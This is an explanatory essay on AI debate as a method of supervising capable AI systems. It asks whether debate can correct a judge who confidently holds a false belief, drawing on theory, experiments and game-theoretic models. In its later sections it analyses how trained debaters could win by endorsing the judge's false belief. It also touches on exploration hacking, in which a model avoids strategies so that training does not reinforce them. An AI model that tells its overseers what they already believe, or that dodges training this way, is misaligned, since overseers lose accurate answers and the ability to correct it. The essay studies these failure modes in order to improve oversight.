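# Whether AI debate can overturn a judge's confident false beliefs

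## What AI debate is, and two ways a judge can be wrong

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train such systems. Developers commonly train AI models on human ratings of their answers, but those ratings become unreliable once the raters cannot tell a right answer from one that merely sounds right. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Debate is meant to help a judge who could not answer the question alone see which of two capable opponents has the better case, because each opponent gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

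A judge can go wrong by lacking information or by already believing something false. Two debaters who compete to bring out facts can clearly help a judge who lacks them. It is much less clear that they can talk a judge out of a confident mistake, and a debater rewarded for winning might do better by agreeing with the mistake.

### The rules of debate and consultancy

In the game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and names the winner. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each towards whatever raises its own chance of winning. The model trains through self-play, competing against copies of itself,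 as programs have done to master Go. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the answer the model would have opened with.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply brings in something the judge had forgotten or never knew, and the exchange ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. A complete comparison of the two places would cover beaches, temperatures and the time of year. The debate follows only the line of argument on which the opponents most disagree, so it can stay short enough for a person to read. The same paper includes a theorem on how much an ideal judge could settle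 in this way.

The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. But experimenters usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, then see whether the honest side wins.

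The 2018 paper contains one small experiment of this kind. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs that saw the whole digit each claimed a different number and took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to its false number in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Irving and colleagues describe the design as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and many later experiments have done the same. Lies succeeded especially often when the liar claimed that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so they couldn't show a blank spot to prove that a digit was not an 8.

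Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and the experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the expert sets out to mislead whenever the assigned answer is false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a chatbot user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

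Beating consultancy is a modest achievement, though, because a consultant who is wrong half the time lowers the accuracy of any judge who tends to defer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think consultancy is probably a weak baseline for that reason. They add open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and also have the judge answer without help. The unaided answer is the more useful comparison because it gives some idea of what the judge would have thought without the debate. Asking the same judge before and after the debate is better still.

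### When the judge already believes the falsehood

In section 5.1 of their paper, Irving and colleagues consider a way debate might fail. Alice opens with a false statement the judge already believes, and they ask whether any argument from Bob could change the judge's mind. Part of the problem is that debates stay short by following a single line of argument, and Bob's line may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. This problem doesn't arise in the holiday example, because the judge has no fixed opinion about passport offices.

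One obstacle is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true instead of whether it follows from the premises. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises don't rule out other things having petals. Many people still judge the argument valid. In 1983, Evans and colleagues measured this bias using valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Participants accepted 92% of the arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not they were valid. When the conclusions were unbelievable, participants accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones.

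These results suggest that an honest debater is at a disadvantage when the judge holds a false belief. At worst, the debater defending that belief has an invalid argument for a believable conclusion, which participants accepted 92% of the time. The honest opponent has a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, which participants accepted less than half the time. But nobody in the 1983 experiment pointed out the flaws in the invalid arguments, as the second debater is supposed to do in a debate.

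The bias could make good and bad arguments for a welcome conclusion look alike, or it could only lower a person's standard for accepting them, so that the person still sees which argument is stronger but accepts more of both. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found mostly the lower standard. Across the whole set, believability did not change people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments, though individual differences in reasoning ability did affect the result. That is mildly good news for debate, but few people care about claims like "roses are flowers", so the result may not hold for beliefs that matter to them. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports a similar bias in models.

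Irving and colleagues argued that above some threshold of judging ability, debate would be limited practically only by the debaters' capacity. They left open whether people are above that threshold and did not test it. They listed possible remedies, including using several judges, training them, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. They also expected skilled debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias, which would help if reducing belief bias is easier than amplifying it, and hurt if amplifying it is easier.

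### Knowledge gaps and false beliefs

A knowledge gap is a lack of information on a question about which the judge has no firm view. The experiment by Michael and colleagues is a nearly pure case, because its questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In 91% of the debates, the judge's prior, meaning the belief held before the debate, was between 45% and 55% for each answer. A good result there shows that debate can fill a knowledge gap, but it is weak evidence that debate can correct an error, because the judges had no firm view to begin with.

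Other fields drew this distinction long ago. *Misinformation and the currency of democratic citizenship* (2000), a study of opinion on welfare, calls people misinformed when they confidently hold wrong beliefs, and reports that such beliefs made it harder to teach them the facts. In *Understanding health knowledge failures*, Schulz and Nakamoto (2025) criticize health surveys for grouping the uninformed and the misinformed together as people who gave wrong answers. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) separated the two in physics teaching by asking students how certain they were of each multiple-choice answer. A wrong answer suggests a guess if the student's certainty is low and a misconception if it is high. The ratings can mislead, however, because a person can report total certainty about something they first thought of a minute ago.

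A false belief can also affect judgments well beyond the point under debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) built its questions around this effect. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to assume that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. If told of an accident in 2000, the same person will more readily believe that it involved a test flight than a commercial one.

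Confidence alone does not necessarily make a judge impossible to correct. By Bayes' rule, the judge's odds for the true answer over the false one after seeing some evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under the true answer than under the false one.

Suppose the honest debater produces evidence that is ten times as likely under the true answer as under the false one. A judge with a knowledge gap starts by giving the true answer a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1. The evidence moves the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%. A judge who confidently believes the false answer starts by giving the true answer a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19. The same evidence moves those odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. The second judge has reasoned correctly but still rules for the wrong side. To rule for the true answer, this judge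 would need evidence more than 19 times as likely under the true answer, and a judge who started at 1% would need evidence more than 99 times as likely.

So even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, that may not be enough. It implies that debates tend to favour the truth, but they must favour it by a wide margin to overturn a judge's confident false belief. The scoring rule also matters, because if the reward depends only on who wins, the honest debater gets no reward for raising the judge's probability for the true answer from 5% to 34%. Michael and colleagues scored debaters on the final probability the judge gave their answer, which would have rewarded that shift.

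Still, the judge at 5% is open to evidence. A second, independent piece of the same strength would bring the odds to 100 to 19, or 84%, and change the verdict. An entrenched false belief is worse because it also distorts how the judge weighs new arguments. Another judge might also start at 5% but treat evidence that deserves a factor of ten as worth a factor of two. This judge would move only to about 10% after the first piece and would need five independent pieces to get past one half. A judge who gives such evidence no weight will never move. Some judges may even update in the wrong direction. Trippas and colleagues cite work by Batson in which evidence against a religious belief sometimes made the belief stronger.

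In effect, the entrenched judge counts the belief twice, once in the starting odds and again when deciding how much weight to give each new fact. The supersonic sceptic does this on hearing of the accident in 2000 and assuming it was a test flight. Some discounting is fair, since a source that contradicts well-established facts deserves less trust, but it can be hard for an outside observer to tell when a judge is discounting too much.

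Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of confident judge differ. *Updating false beliefs* (2023) describes a preregistered study in which people prone to misplaced certainty revised their misconceptions less after corrective feedback. These people feel sure of things while granting that the matter is technically uncertain, or that most people would call it uncertain. People high in well-placed certainty, who see no such doubt in themselves or in most others, learned more from the feedback. The study measured these general habits of mind outside any debate, so an experimenter can't use them to predict which of a judge's particular beliefs will resist correction. But the results suggest that a confidence rating taken before a debate will group together judges who behave quite differently once it starts.

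### Why average accuracy is not enough

Most debate experiments report accuracy, the share of judges who end with the right answer. That number can rise without the debate correcting many of the judges who started out wrong. Take 100 judges, 60 of them right at the start and 40 wrong, and two imaginary debates:

| | Debate A | Debate B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, right after | 50 | 60 |
| Right before, wrong after | 10 | 0 |
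| Wrong before, right after | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 20 | 30 |
| Accuracy before and after | 60% to 70% | 60% to 70% |
| Correction rate | 50% (20 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |
| Harmful reversals among those first right | 17% (10 of 60) | 0% (0 of 60) |

The correction rate is the share of initially wrong judges who end up right. A harmful reversal is a change from a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy rises by ten points in both debates, but debate A corrects twice as many mistaken judges as the other and also misleads ten who had been right.

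Neither measure means much without the other. If every judge ignored the debate and tossed a coin, the correction rate would be near 50%, as in debate A, but the rate of harmful reversals would also be near 50%.

Carro and colleagues instructed a language model to judge debates while holding either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 52.3% to 50.8%, because opposite changes in the two groups partly offset each other. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false belief. Even the separate figures are not correction rates, because some judges with the false general belief had the particular question right before the debate began.

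The rate of harmful reversals also depends on which sessions are counted. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge debates about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of all sessions ended in a harmful reversal, meaning a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Only 64.2% of those judges' sessions began with a right answer, so the rate among the sessions where a harmful reversal was possible was about 13%.

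Researchers who study how people use AI advice sort outcomes in nearly the same way, by whether the person's first answer was right and whether they changed it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this method can't show whether a person relied on advice that matched their first answer. This problem arises about half the time in consultancy. A debate between opposing answers avoids it because one side always argues against the judge's first answer.

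Both measures still count a judge who moves from 5% to 34% as unmoved, and they count correcting a judge who started at 49% the same as correcting one who started at 5%. Rahman and colleagues address the second problem by reporting the rates separately for low, moderate and strong starting confidence. To address the first, an experimenter has to ask judges for a probability both before and after the debate.

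## When argument can move a confident judge: results from theory

Researchers have proved several results about when argument leads a judge to the truth, and each proof assumes something about the judge. The most encouraging results assume a judge who weighs all the evidence correctly. Such a judge can start out confidently wrong and still reach the truth. A judge who misreads evidence may stay wrong, and more evidence moves some of these judges further from the truth.

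### The PSPACE theorem and the last step

In the theorem in their 2018 debate paper, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer only questions solvable in that time. They then add debaters with unlimited computing power. If one debater makes a single statement for H to check, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. If an opponent can reply, H can settle harder questions, and each further exchange extends the range. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go with a limit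 on the number of turns.

The proof is short. Alice wins a debate on question q if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H accepts her case. In symbols:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

By a standard result in complexity theory, every PSPACE problem has this form for some suitable H.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below a very large number. Testing one number is quick, but there are far too many to test. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If her overall total is false, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in two, and they continue until her claim concerns a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge needs to do only some addition and subtraction and this one test. If Alice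 told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

Now suppose the judge is a person who firmly believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 times 13. The question is how many primes there are up to 100. Alice gives the right answer, 25, and says that 15 of them are no greater than 50. Bob challenges her count for the upper half, and then keeps challenging whichever part contains 91. After six challenges, Alice has to defend the claim that 91 is not prime, and the judge rules against her, although every number she gave was correct. If she had said 26 and counted 91 as a prime, Bob could not have beaten her. If both debaters play as well as possible, the debate therefore produces the answer 26, the number of primes up to 100 according to this judge.

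The same is true of any judge who takes the place of H. The formula gives whatever answer follows from that judge's verdicts on the final steps, whether those verdicts are right or wrong. A judge who is right about nearly all of them may still reach the wrong answer, because Bob steers the debate towards a final step the judge gets wrong.

If the game had one more step, Alice could point out that 91 is 7 times 13, and the judge would only have to multiply. So a false belief does harm in this game only if the debate has to end at that belief. Debaters can overcome it if they can break the disputed claim into smaller claims that the judge gets right.

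In the theorem, it matters much less if the judge is wrong about the question as a whole, because H never gives an opinion on how many primes there are. A judge could be certain that the answer was 40 without affecting the result, as long as the judge followed the procedure and let the test of one number decide the winner. But a person with belief bias might not follow it, since someone who is sure of 40 may decide that there must have been a trick in the arithmetic.

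The theorem therefore holds only if the judge is right about the last step and accepts what follows from it. It does not show that people meet these conditions. Under the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE "we can choose" a polynomial-time judge for which debate works, whereas developers have to use the judges they can get. Irving and colleagues describe these arguments as "analogies only".

Later theory still relies on the judge to assess simple claims correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for PSPACE problems, the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the debate transcript. The number of bits inspected grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a constant to the bound. This saves the judge a lot of time, but the verdict then depends on reading very few bits correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and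 colleagues, 2026) improves on the best earlier protocol for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions into subproblems, but it still starts from the idea that debate breaks a complex question into simpler claims that are easy to judge directly. Some other protocols aim to tolerate a certain amount of judge error.

### Debates that reveal one fact at a time

The PSPACE theorem gives little indication of which everyday questions favour the honest side. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this with a simple model that they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, like the pixels of an image. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function of those features. Two debaters who know all the features each state an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time for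 N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features. The model leaves out lies about features, assuming that an opponent would point them out and the judge could check. The judge starts with the correct probabilities for what the world might be like, updates them by Bayes' rule and ends with an estimate. A debater scores higher the closer their own answer is to that estimate and the further away their opponent's is.

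Truth wins if the answer depends on no more than N features, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone. Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge has a correct prior, but this result barely depends on that assumption, because once the judge has seen every relevant feature, the answer follows whatever the judge believed beforehand. The judge does need to know how the features determine the answer. For example, a juror who is sure that innocent people never run from the police will draw the wrong conclusion from undisputed footage of an innocent person running from them.

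If a question depends on even one more feature than the debate has rounds to establish, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey show this with what they call unfair questions, where one side has a longer case to make. Suppose the true answer holds only if ten separate facts are all true, and the judge gives each of them a 10% chance. After the honest debater has established nine, the judge correctly reasons that the true answer still has a probability of only 10%. The tenth fact would raise it to 100%, so the debate needs ten rounds to succeed. If it has only nine, the dishonest debater can win by talking about something else.

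This judge needs ten rounds, each with one sound argument, to change the verdict. After nine, the judge looks a lot like someone with an entrenched false belief, and an experimenter who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the judge was closed to evidence.

Debates on other questions in the model fail for different reasons. On some, a dishonest debater can stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes the opponent one or more rounds to answer, until the judge runs out of patience. On others, each new fact swings the judge from one confident answer to the opposite one, so a judge can be confident and still easily change its answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether swapping the order of speaking changes the debaters' rewards a lot. If it does, the debate is probably far from the truth. This check would detect the swings but miss the ten-fact case, where the judge ends with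 the same wrong answer whoever speaks first.

Debates can do better if some features matter much more than others. In one version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer only half as much as the one before. If the answer varies by at most L across all possible worlds, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. After 25 rounds, the error is at most L/32. So the judge can get close to the truth without hearing everything, if the debaters have time for the points that matter most.

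The model is also simpler when each fact is an independent piece of evidence for or against a claim, like the pros and cons of buying a car. It helps here to work with the logarithm of the odds, because Bayes' rule then becomes addition:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against

Each debater reveals the strongest evidence on their own side first. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge by putting a false prior into the same calculation, but they leave the analysis to later work. If the evidence is independent, the false prior shifts the total once, by a fixed amount, and the honest debater wins if their lead in evidence is larger than that shift. There may not be enough evidence to give the honest debater that lead, but nothing in the judge's reasoning prevents a win.

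That would not be true if the judge did the addition incorrectly. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) also assumes that the judge combines the evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires, which an entrenched judge does not do.

### Rival parties and different starting beliefs

Economists have studied a setting similar to debate, in which a decision maker hears from parties who have a stake in the outcome. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts considered parties with verifiable information that they can withhold but not fake. Competition between such parties does not generally bring out all the relevant facts if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge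 and for strategic sophistication, such as the habit of asking why a party has kept quiet. Gentzkow and Kamenica later gave the condition for full revelation, which is that in each possible state of the world, some party wants that state known.

This result helps a judge who lacks information. Once debaters in a zero-sum game have taken different sides, their interests are completely opposed, so one of them will present any fact that supports the truth. (Whether either debater will take the true side in front of a hostile judge is a separate problem.) The result helps less when the judge has an entrenched false belief. Competition can make up for a judge's missing knowledge and failure to see through the parties' tactics, but more disclosure will not necessarily correct a judge who has all the facts and gives them the wrong weight.

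*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) models two people, Anne and Bob, who start from different beliefs and are about to see the same evidence. Each knows the other's prior, and both update by Bayes' rule. Neither can expect the evidence to move their own belief in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have moved it. But Anne can expect the evidence to move Bob's belief towards hers, and she can expect more informative evidence to move it further. Bob can expect the same about Anne's belief.

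Suppose an honest debater is 95% sure of the true answer, while the judge gives that answer a probability of 5%. Both are about to see the result of a test that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The judge's probability will rise to 10.9% if the result favours the true answer and fall to 2.2% if it favours the false one. The debater thinks a favourable result has a 68% chance, so he expects the judge's probability to be 8.1% on average after the test. He would expect 27.7% if the test were right 90% of the time, and 95% if it were always right. The judge expects the 90% test to lower the debater's probability from 95% to about 72% on average.

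So both of them should welcome a better test, because each expects it to show that the other is wrong. This gives an honest debater a reason to look for clear evidence even when the judge is hostile. It doesn't by itself favour the truth, because a debater who was confidently wrong would expect the same thing. A related result by Francetich and Kreps, which Kartik and colleagues discuss, does favour the truth. If a claim is true, evidence will on average raise a Bayesian's probability for it. In the example, the 90% test would raise the judge's probability for the true answer from 5% to an average of 29%, which still leaves the judge favouring the falsehood on average.

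The theorem assumes that the judge gives no possible answer a probability of exactly zero. If there are more than two possible answers, it also assumes that the two people's priors and the evidence are ordered so that, roughly, a higher test result always points towards a higher answer. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the evidence is not ordered this way and Anne can no longer expect Bob to move towards her. With only two answers, as in most debate experiments, these ordering conditions always hold.

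The most important assumption for debate is that Anne and Bob agree on what the evidence means. They disagree about which answer is true, but they agree on how likely each test result would be if a given answer were true. An entrenched judge doesn't share the honest debater's reading of the evidence. The supersonic sceptic who thinks the accident was a test flight disagrees with the debater about what the accident shows as well as about what is true, so better evidence will not reliably bring them closer together.

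### Judges who misread contrary evidence

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) changed this assumption. In its model, a person must decide between two hypotheses and receives a series of independent signals, each with the same chance of favouring the truth. The person always reads a signal correctly if it agrees with their current belief, but if it disagrees, they have a probability q of misreading it as agreeing. They don't know that they do this, and otherwise follow Bayes' rule. Rabin and Schrag call this confirmatory bias.

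Take signals that favour the truth 70% of the time, and a person who believes the falsehood. Thirty per cent of the signals really do support the false belief. The person also misreads a share q of the other 70%, so the proportion of signals that seem to support the false belief is

0.3 + 0.7q

This is more than one half if q is greater than 2/7 (about 0.29). Above that threshold, evidence that mostly favours the truth will, on average, make the person more confident of the falsehood. In general, if a proportion θ of signals favours the truth, the threshold is q = 1 − 1/(2θ).

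Below the threshold, a person who keeps receiving signals will eventually give up any false belief. Above it, some people never do, and they become more and more certain of the falsehood however much evidence they receive. The table uses Rabin and Schrag's formulas to calculate the chance of this when signals are correct 70% of the time. It covers two starting points: a person with no view, and a person who gives the truth a probability of about 7%, as if they had already counted three more signals for the falsehood than for the truth.

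| Share of contrary signals misread (q) | Signals that seem to support the false belief | Chance of ending certain of the falsehood, starting undecided | Same chance, starting at 7% for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 2% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 19% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 27% | 99% |

The last two columns show that it is easier to fill a knowledge gap than to correct a false belief. Even with a severe bias, a person who starts undecided usually ends up right. At worst, they believe whatever the first signal suggests, which is wrong 30% of the time. A person with the same bias who starts out confidently wrong is very likely to stay wrong. An experiment with undecided judges could therefore produce good results even if debate would almost never correct the same people when they start out confidently wrong.

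The threshold describes the average direction of movement, and individuals can do better or worse. At q = 0.3, just above the threshold, most people who start at 7% still come to believe the truth. Below it, recovery is certain but can be slow. A person who starts at 7% and reads every signal correctly needs seven or eight signals on average to reach 50%. One who misreads a fifth of contrary signals needs about 25, which may be more than a debate has time for.

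Rabin and Schrag point out that some of their assumptions are unrealistic, including that the misreading rate q stays the same however strongly a person believes. They think it is reasonable to expect people with more extreme beliefs to misread more, and they conjecture that their main results would still hold if they did. If q does rise with confidence, the same person might be below the threshold when mildly mistaken and above it when very sure, so it would help to reach judges before they become very sure.

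Another assumption is that people misread contrary evidence as support, but they may only overlook it. Rabin and Schrag expect the same general pattern in that case, but the threshold is much higher. If a person overlooks a share q of the signals that support the truth, then of every 100 signals they notice 30 that support the falsehood and 70(1 − q) that support the truth. The false belief therefore grows only if q is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. A judge who overlooks half of the honest debater's points would still reach the truth eventually, but one who misreads half of them as support for the falsehood probably would not.

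The model also has no second debater to object when the person misreads a signal. Rabin and Schrag note that confirmatory bias depends partly on ambiguity. A teacher may read a pupil's unclear answer as creative or stupid, depending on what the teacher already thinks of the pupil, but a multiple-choice test leaves less room for this. So q probably depends on the evidence as well as on the judge. The judge has much less to misread if debaters can narrow a dispute to something as plain as whether 7 times 13 is 91 than if it ends in a judgment about somebody's motives.

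### Whether longer debates help

Extra rounds can be decisive for a judge who weighs evidence correctly, as in the ten-fact example, but they are likely to do harm when the judge is above the misreading threshold. Staying below that threshold is harder in a debate than in Rabin and Schrag's model, where signals arrive at random and mostly favour the truth. In a debate each side gets the same number of turns, so half the arguments support the falsehood, and the honest side has to win by having stronger ones.

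Suppose that in each round the honest argument is worth two units of log-odds and the dishonest one is worth one. The judge misreads a share q of the honest arguments as equally strong support for the falsehood. The average movement towards the truth in each round is then

2(1 − q) − 2q − 1 = 1 − 4q

The average is positive only if q is below a quarter. If the two arguments were equally strong, it would be −2q, so any misreading would push the judge the wrong way on average.

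Later rounds may be worse than earlier ones. If Kovařík and Carey are right that good debaters use their strongest evidence first, a longer debate adds weaker evidence, and confirmatory bias does the most damage when evidence is weak. Rabin and Schrag consider a person who is only 60% sure of a falsehood, receives signals that favour the truth about 55% of the time, and misreads a third of the signals that contradict their current belief. That person has nearly an 80% chance of never giving up the falsehood. But the dishonest side may run out of arguments first. The honest side's remaining arguments would then be unopposed, and would help on average as long as the judge misread fewer than half of them.

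There is no general answer to how long a debate with a mistaken judge should be. Experimenters could learn more by asking the judge for a probability after every turn. A judge who moves slowly towards the truth may only need more time. A judge who repeatedly becomes surer of the falsehood after hearing the honest debater is probably misreading the arguments, and would benefit more from a clearer argument than from another round. A single move away from the truth proves little, because even a careful judge may lose confidence in a claim if the best argument for it is weaker than expected.

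## Whether debaters gain by telling judges what they already believe

The calculation for longer debates assumes that one side argues for the truth. But a debater who wants to win may prefer not to argue for the truth if the judge is already sure of something false.

### Free choice of side

Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose the same answer, partly so that neither is rewarded just for fooling the judge. In their experiment, they instead assigned each debater a side. They reasoned that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, so a model trained to play as well as possible would become honest.

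Debate experiments still commonly assign each debater a side. Anthropic (2023) used questions with two possible answers, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the basic method as training copies of a model to argue for yes and for no, or for alternative answers. Such experiments measure how often judges pick the true answer when a debater argues for it, but not whether any debater would choose to argue for it. If judges who start out mistaken pick the true answer in 36% of these debates, that figure could fall to zero when debaters choose their own sides, because both might do better by agreeing with the judge.

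### A game with two answers

Tailoring means choosing a side or an argument because it fits what the judge already believes. An invented game shows when tailoring helps a debater win. Two equally good debaters face a judge who is confident of a false answer, and each debater argues for either the true answer or the judge's false one. If they argue for the same answer, each wins half the time. If they argue for different answers, the debater with the true answer wins with probability r. The table shows a debater's chance of winning.

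| | Opponent gives the true answer | Opponent gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 1/2 | r |
| Give the false answer | 1 − r | 1/2 |

If r is 60%, a debater does better by giving the true answer, whatever the opponent does. Against a truthful opponent, a debater wins 50% of the time with the true answer and 40% with a false one. Against an untruthful opponent, those figures are 60% and 50%. The true answer is the better choice for any r above one half, so both debaters give it.

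With r at 36%, the false answer is better whatever the opponent does. It wins 64% of the time against a truthful opponent and 50% against an untruthful one, while the true answer would win 50% and 36%. The result is a confirming equilibrium, in which both debaters endorse the judge's starting view. For any r below one half, this is the only equilibrium, and it is strict, meaning that a debater who departs from it alone does worse.

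Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In this game, that means r must be above one half. It is not enough for r to exceed one half on average across questions if debaters can recognise the questions on which the judge is stubborn.

Debaters lose nothing in the confirming equilibrium, since each still wins half the time. They don't need to cooperate to reach it, either. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might collude on consistent lies if the developer rewarded both for seeming honest, because the game would no longer be zero-sum. But the game in the table is zero-sum, and each debater supports the falsehood only to avoid losing to the other.

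The even split depends on the debaters being equally good. If a debater would win only 30% of the debates in which both defend the false answer, it does better to tell the truth and win 36%. Irving and colleagues note that a debater who is behind has a reason to take risks, and one such risk could be telling an unwelcome truth. But in self-play, neither side is likely to be much weaker than the other.

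Telling judges what they already believe remains an equilibrium for debaters even when they are scored on the judge's confidence instead of the verdict. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes such a rule. If the judge is 75% confident in one debater's answer, that debater gets a small positive reward and the other gets a small negative one. An honest debater who raises the judge's confidence in their answer from 5% to 34% still gets a negative reward, and would have done better by agreeing with the judge.

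### When a better argument exists

In practice, r depends on how well a debater argues for the truth. Suppose an unskilled argument for the truth beats the false answer 36% of the time and a skilled one beats it 70% of the time. The 36% comes from debates before human judges, and the 70% is invented for this example. Debaters who give the same answer still split the reward.

| Debater's strategy | Against the false answer | Against unskilled truth | Against skilled truth |
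|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 50% | 64% | 30% |
| Unskilled truth | 36% | 50% | 50% |
| Skilled truth | 70% | 50% | 50% |

If both debaters give the false answer, either can now raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% by arguing skillfully for the true answer instead, so this is no longer an equilibrium. In every equilibrium of this larger game, both debaters always give the true answer.

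A model in training may still never learn to argue for the truth. Training usually changes a model a little at a time, and arguing well against a confident judge may take practice. Suppose skill runs from 0 to 1, and truthful argument beats the false answer with probability 0.36 + 0.34 × skill. Truthful argument then wins more than half the time only when skill passes about 0.41. A model that has always given the false answer starts at zero, so if it tries the truth in a few debates, it loses 64% of them. Training then pushes it back towards the false answer, so it rarely practises truthful argument and hardly improves at it.

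In symbols, let the model tell the truth in a share x of its debates, with skill k, against an opponent who always gives the false answer. Compared with always giving the false answer itself, it gains

x(0.34k − 0.14)

This is negative when x and k are both small, and 0.20 when both are 1. A model that moves from the first case to the second in small steps has to go through a period in which honesty makes it win less often.

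Whether training makes a model truthful can depend on how often it gives the true answer at the start. In one simple case, both debaters are copies of one model that starts with no skill, and training adjusts x and k at the same rate, each in whatever direction improves the model's results. The model then becomes truthful only if it starts out giving the true answer in more than about half of its debates. If it starts lower, it stops giving the true answer before it has learned to argue for it.

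### Equilibrium and stability in training

A state of this game can be stable in two senses. It may be an equilibrium, where no debater could gain by switching to any other strategy, however different, or it may be a state that training returns to after a small disturbance. In the example with skill, the confirming state is not an equilibrium, but training can still return to it.

Training can drift away from the equilibrium in which both debaters always give the true answer. At that equilibrium, skilled and unskilled arguments win equally often, so the reward doesn't maintain skill. If fewer than about 41% of the debaters' truthful arguments are skilled, a debater who goes back to the false answer will win more than half the time. Irving and colleagues describe a similar cycle in which debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose for a while to a debater that starts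 lying again. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages sometimes prevents this. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should reliably settle on optimal play.

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes a similar distinction in its sketch of a safety case for debate. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) Training may reach a local equilibrium without reaching an approximate global one, in which both debaters play their best strategies most of the time. The safety case depends on reaching the global one, and the team says it has no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a local minimum. It guesses that the main danger is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. But debaters in the confirming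 state may not be hiding anything, and may just never have come across a good argument for the truth.

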